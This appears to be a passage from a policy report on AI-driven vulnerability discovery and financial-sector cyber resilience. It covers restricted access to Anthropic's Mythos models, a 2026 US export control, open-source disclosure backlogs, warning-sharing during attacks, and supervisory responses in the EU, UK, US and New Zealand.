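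Some critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to promote its products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, restricting Mythos protected people less than Anthropic suggested. The ExploitGym results show that Mythos Preview was ahead at writing exploits in May, but writing exploits is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities. Schneier also objects that Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

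#### The US export control of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using either model. Officials were concerned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities.

Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues say that Anthropic disabled the models for foreign users, while the ESRB says it suspended them for all customers to comply. The ESRB's version fits later events better, because the US Commerce Secretary then allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the control on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard that addressed its concern.

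The interruption lasted 19 days. At this year's average rate, about 5,900 new CVEs appear in that time, so a bank that relied on the model to sort and test patches could have built up a serious backlog. The Australian regulator APRA calls this sovereign access risk: the risk that one government's decision about an AI company can disrupt critical work in another country. A bank can reduce the risk by keeping a backup ready, either a model from another country or an open-weight model that nobody can switch off remotely.

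European institutions were already at a disadvantage. The ESRB says that Anthropic and OpenAI did not at first offer their restricted models to EU organisations, and that the later expansion did not reach every member state. It worries that governments could use access to AI models as leverage over other countries. The control's quick removal is only partly reassuring, because another government order could come with as little warning.

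#### Whether a head start protects anyone

A head start helps only if defenders repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. According to EconoTimes' account of the ECB article, Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler security tasks four months after its April release. That gap is at the lower end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The Chinese models are also generally much cheaper than American ones and often open-weight. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had a head start of only about two months on simpler tasks, and the export control took up 19 days of it.

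A slow repair can also take more than four months. If a software maker takes 90 days to produce a patch and a customer takes another 43 days to install it, the median in Verizon's figures, the flaw stays open for 133 days. Even a flaw that Mythos found on its first day would be open when the cheaper models caught up.

The advantage probably lasts longer against difficult attacks because, according to the ECB article, only the most advanced models can manage the harder tests. For those attacks, a few months of restricted access could prevent real harm.

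Maintainers of widely used software should get access to a restricted model first, because one patch from them protects every customer, including those without access. Banks and other operators have a good claim to come next, because nobody else can scan their private code. Once a cheap model can do the same work, restricting access mostly hinders defenders who follow the rules.

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, has said that a bank's lack of early access to Mythos does not excuse slow patching, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Most organisations already know of more flaws than they can repair, so access is probably not their main problem.

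### Reporting flaws to the people who must repair them

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer and waits before publishing the details. Anthropic follows the industry's usual timetable, publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. For example, the details of a flaw found on 1 March become public on 30 May, or around 4 May if the maintainer releases a patch on 20 March. The deadline pressures maintainers to act, and the wait after a patch gives customers time to install it.

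AI makes both periods riskier, because attackers can use it to work out a flaw from its patch or to find an unpatched one. If the chance that somebody else discovers an unpatched flaw is 0.5% a week, the chance over 13 weeks is about 6%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, the chance over 13 weeks is about 49%. A shorter deadline would reduce this risk, but only if maintainers could produce patches faster, and many cannot.

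#### Thousands of reports for volunteers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source components, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in these components. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
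|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the number still open has tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

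The average project has received seven or eight reports. A volunteer with one evening a week for the project who needs two evenings per flaw would take about 15 weeks to deal with them, two weeks longer than the usual deadline. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which only 217 are labelled "fixed". Anthropic's own count of fixes is 629, presumably because the two companies count different things. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. VulnCheck also attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two of them. The small number of attacks does not show that the other flaws were harmless, since private reporting is supposed to give maintainers time to fix flaws before anyone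 attacks.

Poor reports add to maintainers' work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanners. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but the two figures may cover different kinds of report, because VulnCheck says this scanner leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck also counts 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the number of findings marked as fixed.

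Companies that report software flaws could save maintainers time by checking each finding, combining duplicates and attaching a tested patch. They could also report the most dangerous flaws first and hold back minor ones until maintainers have caught up.

#### Paying for repairs that everybody needs

Banks depend on open-source software, but each has little reason to pay for its repair alone. Suppose a flaw in a shared component costs each of 200 banks an expected €10,000, and finding and fixing it would cost €40,000. No single bank would gain by paying, although the repair would save the banks €2 million in total. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may therefore do too little to find and disclose flaws, and they recommend coordinated scanning.

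Coordination also prevents wasted effort. If all 200 banks scan a component separately, its maintainer could receive 200 reports of the same flaw. A joint programme could scan the component once, check the result and pay someone to write the patch.

Crisanto and colleagues explain that a US executive order created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery, checking and patching of vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's security tools. It does not require AI companies to get a licence before they release a model.

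Gold Eagle could reduce duplicate reports and tell maintainers which flaws matter most to hospitals, banks and power companies. But it will not reduce the backlog much unless it brings in people who can write and test patches. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be extremely valuable to spies, so it needs at least as much protection as a bank's attack graph. Foreign companies may hesitate to contribute to it because some US government agencies use such flaws to spy. The government could reassure them by promising to pass every report to the maintainer within a fixed time.

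### Passing on warnings during an attack

A warning from the first victim can protect the others. Suppose an attacker tries the same exploit on 20 banks, moving to a new one every 20 minutes. If the first bank notices after 30 minutes and warns the rest within another 10 minutes, the attacker has reached only three, and the other 17 can block the exploit. If the first bank's lawyers take a day to approve the message, the attacker has tried all 20. If the attacker uses AI agents on all the banks at once, a warning will come too late to prevent the attacks, but it may still help the banks find the intruder before serious damage occurs.

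Hong Kong's monetary authority has set up a task force on AI-driven cyber risks so that public and private experts can exchange warnings quickly. Japan and Singapore have similar arrangements. In Australia, APRA has encouraged organisations with early access to AI models to share what they learn with others.

Banks may still hold back warnings that could reveal their own failures or expose them to legal claims. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend better legal protection, faster exchange and an expectation that members contribute as well as receive, but they accept that political rivalry will limit some sharing between countries. A warning does not need to name the victim, because the address an attack came from, the product it used and a way to block it are usually enough.

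### What supervisors require

Financial supervisors have mostly responded to AI by telling firms to apply existing rules faster, as Crisanto and colleagues found in all the jurisdictions they reviewed. The table separates binding rules from advice in four of those jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules | Requests and advice on AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The ECB's request for action plans by 31 October 2026; examples from the EU supervisory authorities |
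| UK | Existing rules on operational resilience, including impact tolerances | A joint statement by the regulators and Treasury; voluntary industry guidance |
| US | Existing banking rules | Federal Reserve speeches and testimony; guidance from New York's financial regulator |
| New Zealand | Existing rules, with an Operational Resilience Standard from 2028 | Supervisory expectations on AI-related cyber risk |

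#### The European Union

DORA is an EU law that applies directly to financial firms. It covers how they manage technology risks, test their systems, handle incidents and oversee suppliers. In July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises. The ECB's main request in that letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), was based on DORA.

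Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October explaining how it would patch faster, improve monitoring and check its suppliers in the short term, and how it would replace old systems and strengthen recovery over a longer period. The plans had to include resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The ECB said it would compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

A bank would find the letter hard to ignore, even though it is not a new law, because the bank's own supervisor will follow up. The ECB also gave banks more time for the work by postponing an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. That was sensible, since the people who answer such questionnaires are often the ones who need to improve the defences.

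A bank can promise faster patching in a written plan without showing that it can do it. Supervisors would learn more by asking how many days the last ten urgent patches took, and how long the bank needed to restore its payment system in its latest full test.

*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), from the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs), gives more detailed suggestions, including automatic patching for high-risk systems and their backups, and better protection for private source code. The authorities say these examples add no requirements. They also plan to examine in 2027 how well the technology companies most critical to EU finance have prepared for AI-enabled attacks. That review addresses the danger from shared suppliers, which no bank can remove alone.

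Other EU publications offer warnings or analysis and impose no duties on banks. In June, the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" and called on authorities to account for AI in their supervision, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ECB's November article calls for banks, AI developers, security companies and regulators to coordinate their protection. That month, ECB president Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

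The EU also regulates the AI companies themselves. Under its AI Act, makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have extra obligations if they offer the models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission plans to be able to test models itself, including for cyber abilities, in 2027.

#### The United Kingdom, the United States and New Zealand

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury called on British firms to act on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, access and recovery. The FCA later reviewed several firms and found that vulnerability discovery was accelerating faster than their ability to respond. In voluntary guidance, a joint group of authorities and financial firms said it expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. A British firm can ignore the guidance without breaking a rule, but it might then exceed its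 impact tolerances, which supervisors can enforce.

The Federal Reserve has taken a lighter approach. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has told Congress that the new models make finding vulnerabilities much faster. She wants supervisors to talk regularly with banks of all sizes and leave them flexibility in how they adopt AI. New York's financial regulator has issued more specific guidance on reducing exposure, detecting threats and recovering from attacks. CISA's patching deadlines do not bind banks.

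New Zealand's Reserve Bank and its markets regulator have recently set out what they expect of firms on AI-related cyber risk, including controls, governance and preparation for incidents. News Wire reports that the Operational Resilience Standard will go further from 2028 by requiring banks and other deposit takers to identify critical operations, set limits on disruption and improve recovery. Open-weight models will probably be far more capable by then, so a bank that waits for the legal deadline before starting this work could be too late to meet the threat.

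A bank that operates in all four jurisdictions can do most of the work once, because the supervisors ask for much the same things. It should treat DORA and the British tolerances as minimum requirements and use the rest to decide what to improve next.

### Telecommunications and energy

In the EU, telecommunications operators and power companies come under NIS2, a law that is broader than DORA and requires operators to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. DORA and the financial supervisors' letters do not set security standards for these sectors in general. NIS2 is a directive, so each country has to write it into national law, and the details and enforcement can vary more than under DORA. Buch's letter refers banks to national initiatives under NIS2 for further guidance.

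British telecommunications operators also have binding security duties under a 2021 law. In the United States, mandatory cyber security standards apply to the high-voltage grid but not to most local distribution networks. American telecommunications operators have faced weaker requirements.

A bank can therefore meet every financial rule and still depend on a telecommunications operator with lower standards. Buch's letter holds banks fully accountable for the risks of technology services they outsource, and says contracts should reflect the need for rapid repairs. A bank could require its operator to patch exposed routers within a fixed number of days, report intrusions promptly and take part in recovery exercises. A small bank has little bargaining power with a national operator, so it would do better to join other banks in negotiating these terms.
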